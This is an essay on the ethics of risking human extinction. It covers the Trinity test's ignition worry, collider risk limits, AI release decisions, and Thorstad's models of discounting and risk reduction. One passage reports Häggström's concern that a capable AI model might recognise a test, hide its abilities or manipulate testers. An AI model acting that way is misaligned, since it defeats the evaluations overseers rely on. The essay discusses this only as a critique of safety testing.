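Chappell argues that a childless world could be a terrible loss even if no one has a duty to reproduce, and compares having children to donating an organ. The life of a patient with kidney failure is valuable, and you could save it by giving up one of your kidneys, but you are entitled to refuse. An unwanted pregnancy intrudes on someone's body even more than losing a kidney does, so no one has to create a child, even if the child's life would be good.

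Beard and Kaczmarek similarly suspect that the procreation asymmetry appeals to many people partly because they think prospective parents should be free to decide whether to have children. If so, our judgements about couples are poor evidence that happy lives add nothing of value. Thornley's scratched-finger example fits this explanation. When humanity's future requires one person to suffer a scratch, and nobody has to bear or raise a child against their will, far fewer people are comfortable refusing.

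The survival of the species also doesn't depend on any particular couple. Suppose four billion people are young enough to have children and 99 percent of them decide not to. The other 40 million would still have about 50 million children if each couple had two or three. Similarly, a dying language survives only if enough people learn it, but no particular person is obliged to take lessons. A government worried about a falling population can pay for childcare and fertility treatment, and ask for volunteers, without forcing anyone.

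The case is difficult when everyone refuses to have children. Each person would be within their rights, just as each of us may keep both kidneys, but together they would end human history. It seems best to accept that this could be a very great loss even if nobody did anything seriously wrong. Parfit's judgement that the thousand-year people act wrongly is easier to share, because they want only a longer life and are not protecting themselves from unwanted pregnancies.

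People may refuse to have children because they have a right to control their own bodies. That right does not permit a government to risk a nuclear war or a laboratory to be careless with a deadly virus. Doing either also endangers other people's freedom to have children. So the childless couple is not a counterexample to the claim that recklessly preventing future people's existence is a serious wrong.

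But wrongs to the living and the dead don't support that claim enough, because they don't grow in proportion to the number of people who would never live. Parfit's existential benefits and Chappell's impersonal reasons do grow in proportion to that number, if we may add them up. Frick's reason doesn't depend on the number, but it could still make it seriously wrong to risk ending humanity while it flourishes. None of the three requires the people who never exist to be victims, and the claim is easier to defend without that assumption.

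## The Trinity test and other risks taken with everyone's life

On 16 July 1945, American scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test they called Trinity. They worked for the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme to build the bomb. Three years earlier, some of them had worried that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire and kill everyone on Earth. Whether the test was reckless depends on what they knew about that danger and what they had to gain.

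### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

At a small meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the worry that an atomic bomb could set the air on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. If a bomb made the air hot enough for this to happen, the energy might heat the air next to it, and so on around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train east to discuss this with Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. Wiescher and Langanke report in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024) that the two men decided they needed experiments to confirm that the air would not catch fire.

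Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion, did the calculation. In an interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe remembers finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and quickly convincing Teller. Teller later had another physicist, Emil Konopinski, study the problem in more detail at Los Alamos.

In 1946 Konopinski, Teller and their colleague Cloyd Marvin set out the reasoning in a secret report. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the fragments fly apart and heat the nuclei they hit. But some of the energy passes to electrons, which emit it as X-rays, and these escape because air is transparent to them. Fusion can spread only if it supplies energy faster than radiation removes it. They found that the loss was always greater than the gain, and called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. With a safety factor of 3, the hot air would lose three units of energy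 for every unit it gained, and would cool. The margin shrinks at higher temperatures, which only far more powerful bombs could reach.

They left some questions open. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they estimated it from the size of the nuclei. They also allowed for a "distant probability" that the burning might spread in a more complicated way, and ended by calling further work highly desirable. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that they gave no probability of catastrophe and no result from which to derive one. In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee measured the reaction and found it less likely than the report had assumed.

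The report dates from the year after the test, although Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, treats its last sentence as a doubt that the project ignored when it went ahead. Bethe told Horgan it was absolutely clear beforehand that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and that on the day he worried only that it would fizzle. But Wiescher and Langanke think nobody could rule out ignition without measurements.

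Both views are reasonable. If Bethe's argument was sound, the air could not ignite, so the remaining risk was that the argument contained a mistake. Suppose there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that he had made a serious mistake and, if he had, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the air would ignite. The overall risk would be one in a million, even though he had calculated it to be zero.

### The figure attributed to Compton

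A well-known figure for the risk comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Compton for *The American Weekly*. According to Kent, Compton said he would not have proceeded if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that calculation had shown it to be slightly less. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives the same limit. Horgan gives one in three million, which is a ninth as large and appears to be the same phrase with the numbers swapped.

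Kent cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had earlier written that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton. Kent suspects that Compton did cite the figure, because Compton never corrected a story that made him look willing to gamble with humanity's future.

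The figure is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous the test was, but it may show how much risk one senior scientist was willing to accept. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million meant 6,900 expected deaths. Buck also reported Compton saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

### Why the test went ahead

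Los Alamos had two designs for a bomb. The simpler one fired one piece of uranium at another, and the Americans were sure enough of it to drop it on Hiroshima without a full test. But enriched uranium was so scarce that they could make very few of these bombs. The other design, which was much more complicated, used explosives to crush a ball of plutonium. The Los Alamos historian Carr (2021) explains in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* that the builders did not want to try it for the first time over enemy territory, where the enemy might recover the plutonium if the bomb failed.

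The date was a political choice. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, wanted Truman to know before negotiating whether the bomb worked. According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer had pressed on because they feared that Hitler's scientists would build a bomb first. Germany's surrender in May had removed that reason for haste, but the war with Japan was still going on.

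By the night of the test, atmospheric ignition had become a joke, and the physicist Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on it. The planners took radioactive fallout more seriously. They had 144 soldiers ready to evacuate people living nearby and had prepared two false press releases. One blamed the noise on an exploding ammunition dump, and the other added that the dump had contained gas shells, which would explain an evacuation if one was needed. When rain threatened to wash fallout onto the surrounding area, they delayed the explosion by an hour and a half but still went ahead that day.

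### What makes a risk reckless

Whether running a known risk is reckless depends on how likely the harm is, what the person hopes to gain, and how easily they could avoid the danger or learn more about it. Someone who should have known about a danger but didn't is negligent, not reckless.

By this standard, one participant in a test can be reckless while another is not. Bethe had good reason to believe that the air could not ignite. Compton, if Buck reported him accurately, believed there was a real chance of killing everyone. He could easily have settled his doubts by reading Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones, which Bethe says he never saw. Going ahead without reading them would have been reckless even though there was no danger. In the same way, it is reckless to fire a revolver at a stranger if you believe one of its six chambers is loaded, even if all of them are empty.

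The man with the revolver does wrong even though nobody gets hurt, because he controls only whether to pull the trigger, not which chamber comes up. He decides that the stranger's life matters less than whatever he gets out of it. Kumar's speeding driver similarly wrongs the child he happens to miss.

When the risk is extinction, we have a further reason to condemn it without waiting for the harm. A driver who kills someone can go to prison, and his insurer can pay the family, but after extinction nobody would be left to punish or compensate. People can look back only on gambles that humanity survived, so if we condemned only the failures, we would never condemn any.

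The people with the clearest complaint about a real risk of igniting the atmosphere would have been the 2.3 billion alive in 1945, most of whom had no say in American policy. Those of us born later have a complaint that is much harder to state than theirs, though that doesn't make the risk acceptable. We would never have existed if the atmosphere had burned, but most of us would probably not have existed if the scientists had called off the test either, because the end of the war changed when couples met and conceived.

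### A collider with a "comfortable margin"

Around 2000, physicists had to answer a similar question about a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared that it would create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would set off a runaway reaction and consume the Earth. There were good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups of physicists also argued from experience, since cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space and the Moon and the stars have survived them.

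One group concluded that the risk of the collider destroying the Earth during its ten-year life was below two in 100 million. Kent points out that with six billion people alive, a risk at that limit would still mean 120 expected deaths. The group also wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but 50 million ten-year runs at that limit would have about a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth.

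The other group said a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. But he understood that the government had already approved the experiments, partly because of their original paper, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

These figures are upper limits, and the true risk may have been zero. The physicists were probably right that the collider was safe. But they were also prepared to call it safe at a level of risk that hardly anyone would accept.

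Kent applies the standard of the rules that protect the public from radiation to the collider. He calculates that we would have to keep the risk of catastrophe below about one in a quadrillion (10<sup>−15</sup>) per year, even if we placed no value on future generations. This seems too strict to use. The chance that a physicist has made a mistake in a safety argument is surely greater than one in a quadrillion, so nobody could show that an experiment met the standard. But Kent's calculation shows that we can find a one in 10,000 risk outrageous without counting future people.

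### A taxi and a rising bridge

Häggström makes a similar argument about artificial intelligence. He imagines sitting in a taxi with his two closest family members. A bridge ahead has begun to rise, and the impatient driver suggests jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would refuse.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to decide in August 2025 whether to release GPT-5. He sees three differences. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a new model is to cause a catastrophe, the stakes are far larger, and only the driver asks the people he puts at risk. He thinks each is a reason for Altman to be more careful than the driver.

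The larger stakes support this conclusion less clearly than the other two differences do. An advanced AI might cure diseases as well as kill everyone, whereas the driver offers a gain of only five minutes. Häggström believes the possible loss from AI is still many orders of magnitude greater than the gain. This is plausible for a single release, but less obvious for the development of AI as a whole.

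The heads of the companies know about the risk. Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and in 2023 Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, put the risk at between 10 and 25 percent. Häggström suggests that they carry on because they think someone else will build the technology anyway, trust themselves more than their competitors, are confident of solving the problems in time, and face commercial pressure. He adds that these explanations don't excuse their behaviour.

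The first two reasons could justify taking the risk if they were true. If a less careful company would take the same risk anyway, holding back might achieve nothing. But every company can make this argument about the others, and if they all act on it, they create the danger each one cites.

The companies test their models before release, but Häggström doubts that testing can show the models are safe. Testers can't try every situation a model will meet, and a capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. A model that is good at manipulating people could also manipulate the testers. He thinks the developers should have to prove that the risk is small.

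### Eight thousand deaths or ten billion

Häggström asks whether a one in a million risk of killing everyone would be low enough. With eight billion people alive, that risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He gives this figure great weight but does not call it decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms can lead to absurd conclusions.

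Counting future people makes the figure much larger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth, so a one in a million risk of losing all those lives is an expected loss of 10 billion. Some of his other estimates, which allow for people settling other galaxies, are so large that even a risk of 10<sup>−30</sup> would mean an expected loss of trillions of lives. Häggström thinks that crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe through some unlucky chain of events, so taking these numbers literally would make it impossible to live.

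Häggström has some sympathy with longtermism but now considers it "an impractical detour" in arguments about AI. He asks why we should argue about people a million years from now when AI threatens to kill us and everyone we love by 2030. In August 2025 he judged the risk to be well above 10 percent. Even a 10 percent risk means 800 million expected deaths among people now alive, which is reason enough to stop without counting future people.

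Counting future people matters more when the risk is small and the benefit large. If Compton thought that the bomb would shorten the war and save 100,000 lives, then a three in a million risk of killing everyone, or 6,900 expected deaths, looks worth taking as long as only the living count. Including 10<sup>16</sup> future people raises the expected loss to 30 billion lives, more than ten times the number of people then alive. Someone who leaves future people out of the argument can therefore still condemn a 10 percent risk, but may have to accept one of three in a million.

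### Accepting 2 percent again and again

In *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. In February 2023, while working at OpenAI, he said his own "might be as high as 0.02". That is twice the risk of jumping the bridge, and if the catastrophe were extinction, a risk that high would mean 160 million expected deaths.

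Häggström describes the number slightly differently, as the risk of extinction below which Aaronson would not want to halt AI development. He says Aaronson's reason is the hope that AI will save us from other dangers. Aaronson does express that hope, but he defines the number only in terms of knowledge. The difference matters because someone who expects AI to prevent other catastrophes could accept a higher risk from AI and still improve humanity's chances overall.

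Häggström mainly warns against applying the number to one model at a time. If OpenAI may take a 2 percent risk with GPT-5, it can claim the same allowance for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and its competitors can claim it for their models. The chance of surviving *n* such risks is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. It falls to about 82 percent after 10 releases and about 49 percent after 35, which makes extinction slightly more likely than survival.

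This calculation assumes that every release carries a 2 percent risk, however well the earlier ones went. The risks may not be independent. If the danger depends mostly on whether one general training method produces obedient models, then several safe releases would be some evidence that the next one is safe. But each new model is more capable than the last, so the evidence from weaker models may not apply to it.

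The Faust parameter works better as a limit on the total risk from all releases. To keep the total risk from 35 equally dangerous releases at 2 percent, each could carry a risk of only about 0.058 percent, or one in 1,700. Somebody would also have to divide the 2 percent among companies, since a company that considers only its own releases will use more than its share.

### Asking eight billion people

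The taxi driver can ask everyone in the car. In medicine, a doctor asks for the patient's informed consent, and the patient can refuse. If we applied the same rule to large projects, each of the eight billion people affected by advanced AI would have a veto. Somebody would always object, and Häggström thinks technological progress would stop. If a majority decided instead, the people who voted against the project would still bear the risk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström quotes, therefore thinks we should not call it informed consent unless each person has a veto.

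Häggström's alternative is collective consent through democratic elections in which voters are well informed and AI risk is central to the campaigns. He thinks we have had nothing like this. Even an ideal American election would leave out about 96 percent of humanity.

A fair vote could still make a risk more legitimate, though not everyone would have consented. We let governments approve airports and chemical plants over some people's objections, partly because most of us benefit from such decisions over a lifetime and partly because those who are harmed can claim compensation. No one could claim compensation after extinction. The argument from shared benefits might still apply, but only if the benefits reach most of the people at risk.

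Future people can't vote, refuse, or choose anyone to speak for them. For those who will exist whatever we do, we could ask what would be in their interests, as a court does for a small child. This is harder for people whose existence depends on our choices, because philosophers disagree about whether existing is in their interests at all. We also can't rely on later approval to justify a gamble, because the people who may well be glad we took it will be born only if it succeeds.

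### A risk with no living victims

Most of what is wrong with these gambles concerns living people, who might die, have not agreed to the risk, and may gain little from it. To see how much of the wrong remains when no living person is at risk, suppose that humanity has died out peacefully except for one old woman. A vault under her house holds frozen eggs and sperm, and machines that will begin raising children a century after her death. She has good reason to expect that their descendants will flourish. Before sealing the vault, she could spend five minutes checking the cooling system, but she skips the check because she wants her tea. Skipping it leaves a 1 percent chance that the vault will fail and nobody else will ever be born.

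She takes the same risk as the taxi driver to save the same five minutes, but she endangers no living person, and there is nobody she could have asked for consent. We can also leave out the wishes of the dead by supposing that the vault's builders made it as an engineering exercise and never cared whether anyone used it.

Most of us would probably still think she acted wrongly. A necessitarian couldn't agree, even if she had unplugged the vault on purpose, because everyone born from it would be a contingent person. Two explanations of why she acted wrongly don't require a victim. On the total view, she was wrong to risk so many good lives, and Frick could say she was wrong to treat the survival of humanity as less important than a cup of tea.

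But the wrong seems less serious than the taxi driver's, and the difference grows as caution requires more sacrifice. Suppose that to remove the 1 percent risk, she would have to tend the machines from morning to night for her remaining twenty years. If 10<sup>16</sup> people might descend from the vault, the risk amounts to an expected loss of 100 trillion lives, and on the total view she must give up the twenty years. Many people would admire her for doing it but wouldn't think she had to. They would be much less forgiving of a refusal if she were the only person able to tend a machine that had a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion living people.

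## Counting future people less because humanity may die out

The last section's expected losses of 10 billion and 100 trillion lives came from multiplying a risk by 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. That calculation assumes that avoiding one danger would secure all of those lives, when something else might kill everyone a century later. Economists allow for this by giving benefits less weight the further in the future they are.

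The best-known example is the Stern Review, Nicholas Stern's 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change. It put the chance of humanity dying out at 0.1 percent a year, according to the online essay *Extinction risk and longtermism*. Humanity's chance of surviving a century is then 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90 percent, so a benefit to people a hundred years from now gets about 90 percent of the weight of the same benefit today. At 1 percent a year, the weight would be 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent. We can expect a sea wall that would save 1,000 people a century from now if humanity survives to save 905 at Stern's rate and 366 at the higher one.

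### A weight for probability

The 90 percent weight reflects the chance that humanity will survive, not a view that people born in the next century matter less than we do. There is a 90 percent chance that the wall will have 1,000 people to save, each of whom counts in full, and a 10 percent chance that nobody will be there. The same weighting applies to people who are already alive. A treatment that will stop today's infants from going blind at eighty gets a weight of 92 percent, because those infants will also miss the benefit if humanity dies out first. If we learned that humanity was certain to survive the century, all these weights would rise to 100 percent.

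Someone who thinks that later welfare matters less in itself would discount it even if humanity were certain to survive. In *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, Beckerman and Hepburn (2007) complained that Stern had ignored "agent-relative" ethics, on which what we ought to do can depend on our own ties to the people affected. They trace the idea to David Hume and think most of the public would agree with it. A person who accepts it could multiply two weights, say 90 percent for the chance that future people will exist and 50 percent for their distance from us. New evidence about asteroids or pandemics could change only the first weight.

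Stern's weight also makes sense only for dangers that leave nobody alive. If a nuclear war killed most people, our carbon emissions would still harm the survivors, and even if humans died out, other species would probably outlast us.

The weight suits decisions that don't affect whether humanity survives, such as whether the town should line its pit of toxic waste when there is a 10 percent chance that everyone will be dead before the waste leaks. It doesn't suit a decision about deflecting an asteroid, because a programme that raises our chance of surviving the century from 90 to 95 percent changes the weight for people alive at the end of the century and for everyone after them.

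### The Paradox of Doom

This distinction matters for *The Paradox of Doom*, in which the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) claim that the greater the threat of extinction, the less incentive people have to prevent it.

In each period of their model, each person has a probability *m* of dying, and humanity has a probability *M* of dying out. A selfish person cares about consumption *t* periods ahead only if she will be alive to enjoy it, and it makes no difference to her whether she dies alone or with everyone else. She therefore gives that consumption a weight of (1 − *m*)<sup>*t*</sup>(1 − *M*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

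It does make a difference to someone who cares equally about all her descendants. If births replace the relatives who die, her family stays the same size for as long as humanity lasts, and the weight she gives to future consumption is (1 − *M*)<sup>*t*</sup>. Suppose *m* is 1 percent a year and *M* is 0.1 percent. The selfish person gives consumption a century from now a weight of 33 percent, while she gives it 90 percent. If *m* doubled, the selfish person's weight would fall to 12 percent, but hers would not change so long as births kept up. If *M* rose to 1 percent, her weight would fall to 37 percent, because after extinction there would be nobody left to have children.

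(Growiec and Prettner also consider the point of view of a gene. A child carries only half of each parent's genes, so births make up for individual deaths only in part.)

So people who come to think extinction is more likely should care less about consumption in the distant future. Growiec and Prettner infer that they will also invest less in preventing extinction, but this doesn't follow, because nobody in the model can lower *M*. The model describes how people should value the future when the hazard is fixed.

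Suppose a patient learns that she has a 20 percent chance of dying this year unless she has an operation. She now has less reason to pay into her pension, but much more reason to have the operation than if her risk were 1 percent. Growiec and Prettner admit an exception of this kind when people believe that an intervention will lower the risk. But nobody would pay for an intervention to prevent extinction without believing that it might lower the risk, so the exception covers nearly every case the paradox was meant to apply to.

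The claim does hold for some projects whose benefits come late. If an asteroid will arrive in 300 years, a high chance that we destroy ourselves before then is a reason to spend less on deflecting it.

The paradox also probably doesn't explain why governments neglect extinction risk now. Growiec and Prettner say that governments behave as if *M* were close to zero, and a risk that people ignore can't be making them impatient. They also cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33 percent a year on average. A rise in *M* from 0.1 to 1 percent would be small by comparison.

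### Halving a 20 percent risk

A better test of whether greater danger weakens the case for prevention is to model people reducing the danger and measure what they gain. The philosopher David Thorstad does this with a model he credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) uses it to argue that believing that risk is high tends to weaken the case for reducing it, and *High risk, low reward* develops the argument further. Thorstad is willing to grant the total view, so the argument doesn't depend on doubts about whether contingent people count.

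Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value, *v*, that the extinction hazard in every century is *r*, and that nothing of value follows extinction. Let *V* be the expected value of the future. With probability 1 − *r* we survive this century, gain *v*, and then face the same prospects as before. So

*V* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *V*), which gives *V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

Suppose we can cut this century's hazard by a fraction *f* without changing the hazard in any later century. Our chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. If we survive, we gain *v* + *V*, which equals *v*/*r*. The cut is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*.

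With a hazard of 20 percent, the future is worth 4*v*. Halving this century's hazard to 10 percent raises that to 0.9 × 5*v*, or 4.5*v*, a gain of 0.5*v*, or half a century's value. With a hazard of 2 percent, the future is worth 49*v*, and halving this century's hazard raises it to 49.5*v*, which is the same gain. A higher hazard leaves more danger to remove, but it also shortens the future we would save, and the two effects cancel exactly.

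If we measure cuts in percentage points, a cut of a given size is worth less when the danger is greater. Lowering this century's hazard by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.001 × *v*/*r*, which is 0.5*v* when the hazard is 0.2 percent but only 0.005*v* when it is 20 percent. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion is therefore correct here, but only because we assume the danger continues at the same level in every later century.

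Half a century of life for everyone on Earth is still an enormous benefit, and a government that could halve the risk should be willing to pay a great deal to do so. But the benefit isn't astronomical, and it is proportional to the reduction in risk we can achieve. *High risk, low reward* gives the example of an action that cuts the risk by a trillionth. This is worth a trillionth of a century of human existence, which may be less than the value of lifting several people out of poverty.

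Reducing risk is worth more in this model under some other assumptions. For example, if one action could halve the hazard in every century, from 20 to 10 percent, the future would be worth 9*v* instead of 4*v*. But we would need to find something we could do today that would still protect people thousands of years from now.

Later centuries might also be worth more than this one, because more people would be alive or their lives would be better. Suppose the tenth century from now would be worth 10*v*, the hundredth 100*v*, and so on. Halving this century's hazard of 20 percent is then worth 2.5*v*. If value instead grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century is worth 100*v*, halving the hazard is worth 22.5*v*. Growth makes more difference when the hazard is lower, because humanity is more likely to reach the more valuable centuries. With a constant hazard of 0.2 percent, halving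 this century's hazard is worth 250*v* in the first case and about 250,000*v* in the second.

### If the danger passes

Reducing this century's hazard is worth far more if the danger is temporary. Suppose the hazard is 20 percent this century but will fall to 0.1 percent in every later century. If we survive this century, the future after it is worth *v*/0.001, or 1,000*v*. We have an 80 percent chance of surviving, so that future is worth 800*v* today. Halving this century's hazard raises our chance to 90 percent and the value to 900*v*, a gain of 100*v*. That is 200 times the gain when the hazard stays at 20 percent.

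| Hazard in every later century | Value of the future with a 20 percent hazard now | Value with this century's hazard halved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 4*v* | 4.5*v* | 0.5*v* |
| 1 percent | 80*v* | 90*v* | 10*v* |
| 0.1 percent | 800*v* | 900*v* | 100*v* |
| 0.01 percent | 8,000*v* | 9,000*v* | 1,000*v* |

When the danger is temporary, a higher risk this century strengthens the case for reducing it. If the risk were 2 percent this century and 0.1 percent in each later century, halving this century's risk would gain only 10*v*.

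The danger also has to pass soon for reducing it to be worth much. If the hazard stays at 20 percent for two centuries before falling to 0.1 percent, halving this century's risk is worth about 80*v*. That value drops to 14*v* if the hazard stays at 20 percent for ten centuries, and back to 0.5*v* if it stays there for fifty. *High risk, low reward* compares two people who each have a 20 percent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Each can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first should spend a lot on getting through the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die before the year is over and would do better to enjoy the time that remains.

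Astronomical estimates of the value of preventing extinction therefore don't require a guarantee that future people will exist. In the example where the future is worth 800*v*, there is a one in five chance that nobody will live after this century. The estimates do require humanity to be very safe later on if it survives this century. If the risk stayed at the one in six that Ord estimates for this century, humanity's expected future would be only five more centuries. MacAskill's future of a million years requires the risk to fall to around one in 10,000 per century.

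Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives depends on the same assumption. It comes from imagining a billion people alive at a time for a billion years, each living for a century. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calculates how many of these people we should expect if the risk of extinction is constant. We should expect four billion if the risk is 20 percent per century, and about a trillion if it is 0.1 percent, which is a ten-thousandth of Bostrom's figure. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting the full billion years, the risk would have to be below about two in a million per century.

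Allowing for later extinction risks reduces the expected losses in the last section. There, a one in a million risk of extinction seemed to mean an expected loss of 10 billion lives. If humanity would otherwise face a 0.1 percent risk of extinction in every later century, the expected loss is about a million lives, which is still more than a hundred times the 8,000 expected deaths among people alive now.

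The same correction can determine whether a project is worth paying for. Thorstad discusses a proposal by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie to spend $250 billion on reducing the risk of extinction from pandemics and biological weapons by 1 percent of its current level. On one of their estimates, that risk is 2 percent per century, so the spending would lower it by 0.02 percentage points. They assume that humanity would otherwise keep a population of ten billion for a million years, so extinction would mean losing 10<sup>16</sup> years of life. The programme would then save an expected two trillion years of life, at 12.5 cents per year.

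Thorstad points out that dangers other than biological ones may end humanity. If the total hazard is 20 percent in every century, extinction now would deprive us of only about five centuries, or 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> years of life. If the programme reduces the risk only in this century, it costs $250 per year of life saved, compared with the roughly $100 that Thorstad gives for the best global health charities. But if the total hazard is forecast to fall to 0.1 percent after this century, the same programme costs only $1.25 per year of life saved.

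### Whether later centuries will be safer

Some dangers last as long as their causes, while others come from a change that happens only once. Nuclear arsenals are in the first group, since each decade we keep them brings another chance of war. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, which borrows this distinction from Owen Cotton-Barratt, puts superintelligent AI in the second. It may kill us all, but if we survive its arrival, the danger may be over. If humanity faced a 20 percent risk of extinction once, it would have an 80 percent chance of surviving, but if it faced that risk in each of ten centuries, its chance would be 11 percent. The essay adds that superintelligence may be impossible, in which case we will never face that danger.

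Thorstad doubts that the total risk will fall far enough. People who think the risk is high now usually blame new technology, and later technology will be more powerful. *High risk, low reward* considers three reasons for expecting the risk to fall.

One argument that existential risk will fall is that humanity will grow wiser. Ord hopes that we will become more patient and prudent, but Thorstad finds little explanation of how this would happen or why it would cut the risk a hundredfold or more.

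Another reason to expect the risk to fall is that we will grow richer. Extra consumption matters less to rich people, who also have more to lose, and Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a society that managed its resources well would eventually spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. But in his model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction fear engineered pandemics and AI, which come from advances in technology. Safety also benefits the whole world, so each country has a reason to let others pay for it.

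The third is that we will settle other planets. A colony on Mars would survive an asteroid that destroyed life on Earth. But Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at one in 10,000 this century, a tiny part of the total. A hostile superintelligence that had conquered the Earth could probably conquer Mars too.

Richard Yetter Chappell is more hopeful about space. In *x risk agnosticism*, he suggests that humanity may spread so widely through space that no disaster could reach every settlement before some had founded new ones. Thorstad thinks this would take many millennia, which is too long if the risk stays high in the meantime. Chappell replies that nobody can be so confident about the limits of technology even a few centuries from now.

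Chappell also suggests that a well-designed AI could keep us safe by watching for threats everywhere and stopping them. But a system able to watch everyone forever could also make a tyranny permanent, and Chappell says we would need strong liberal protections against its abuse. *High risk, low reward* leaves AI aside as too complicated to settle in one paper. This is a serious gap, because AI is among the main reasons people give for thinking the danger will pass.

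### Averaging over the possibilities

Nobody knows which of these forecasts is right. The main reply to Thorstad is that we should therefore average across the models instead of using only the likeliest one. This means calculating the value of reducing the risk under each model and weighting each result by how probable we think that model is.

Suppose you are 90 percent sure that the hazard will stay at 20 percent in every century, and give a 10 percent chance to it falling to 0.1 percent after this one. Halving this century's risk is then worth 0.9 × 0.5*v* + 0.1 × 100*v*, or 10.45*v*. Nearly all of that value comes from the possibility you consider unlikely. If you instead averaged the two later hazards, you would get about 18 percent and wrongly value the same reduction at only 0.56*v*.

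The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that Stern's rate of 0.1 percent a year was at least ten times too high. If humanity's true risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, it has about one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. If the risk is 0.01 percent a year, the chance is 37 percent. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should therefore put the chance of survival at about 18 percent, whereas a single rate halfway between them would give 0.4 percent. Almost all of the 18 percent comes from the lower rate, because if the higher one is correct, there will almost certainly be nobody left by then.

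*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5 or 10 percent probability that something will secure our long-term survival, though its writer calls this a subjective judgement in the comments. Chappell puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about 1 percent, and thinks the risk is probably low enough that humanity will never suffer one. But because some credible models imply a high risk now and a very low risk later, Chappell thinks we should spend a substantial amount on reducing it, but rejects the extreme view that we should spend almost everything on it. In a later essay, Chappell writes that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high.

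Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, objects that people can't assign a probability of 1 percent to whatever they like. His example is an invented "time of carols hypothesis", according to which all future people will be bound and made to hear Christmas carols without end, and to which he would give a probability below 10<sup>−100</sup>. There are countless strong claims about the distant future, and most must have tiny probabilities because they can't all be true. The forecast behind the largest estimates combines several such claims: that the risk is very high now, that it will fall within a few centuries to a ten-thousandth of its present level or less, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years.

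Thorstad adds that defenders of longtermism also rely on small chances when answering several other questions. If someone relies on a 1 percent chance that the risk will fall, a 1 percent chance that the population will be vast, and a 1 percent chance that their moral theory is correct, the combined chance is one in a million, assuming the three are independent.

Chappell replied in the comments that the carols aren't remotely as credible as a temporary period of danger, and that the 1 percent was only an illustration. Chappell was objecting that Thorstad had called the arguments for a temporary danger "inconclusive", as if that were enough to dismiss it. Chappell is right that it isn't enough, because an inconclusive case can still justify a probability of 1 percent or more. People in every century will also want to avoid extinction, so they will have a reason to reduce the risk, whereas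 nobody has a reason to bring about endless carols. But Thorstad is right that we need an argument for the probability, especially when the forecast is that the risk will never rise again.

The value of reducing risk also depends on how quickly our confidence should fall as we imagine safer futures. A 1 percent chance that the hazard drops to 0.1 percent adds about 1*v* to the value of halving this century's risk. A 0.1 percent chance that it drops to 0.01 percent adds the same amount, and so does a 0.01 percent chance that it drops to 0.001 percent. In these examples, our confidence falls tenfold with each tenfold improvement in safety, so no single forecast dominates the total. If our confidence falls more slowly, the safest futures dominate and the value of preventing extinction becomes astronomical, while if it falls faster, those futures hardly matter.

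## A government's budget for preventing catastrophes

Preventing extinction would matter a great deal even if contingent people counted for nothing, because an event that ended humanity this decade would kill about eight billion people who already exist. A government that cared only about its living citizens would still have to decide how much of their money to spend on lowering that risk, just as officials decide whether to spend money on a crash barrier for a dangerous road.

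### Putting a price on a small risk

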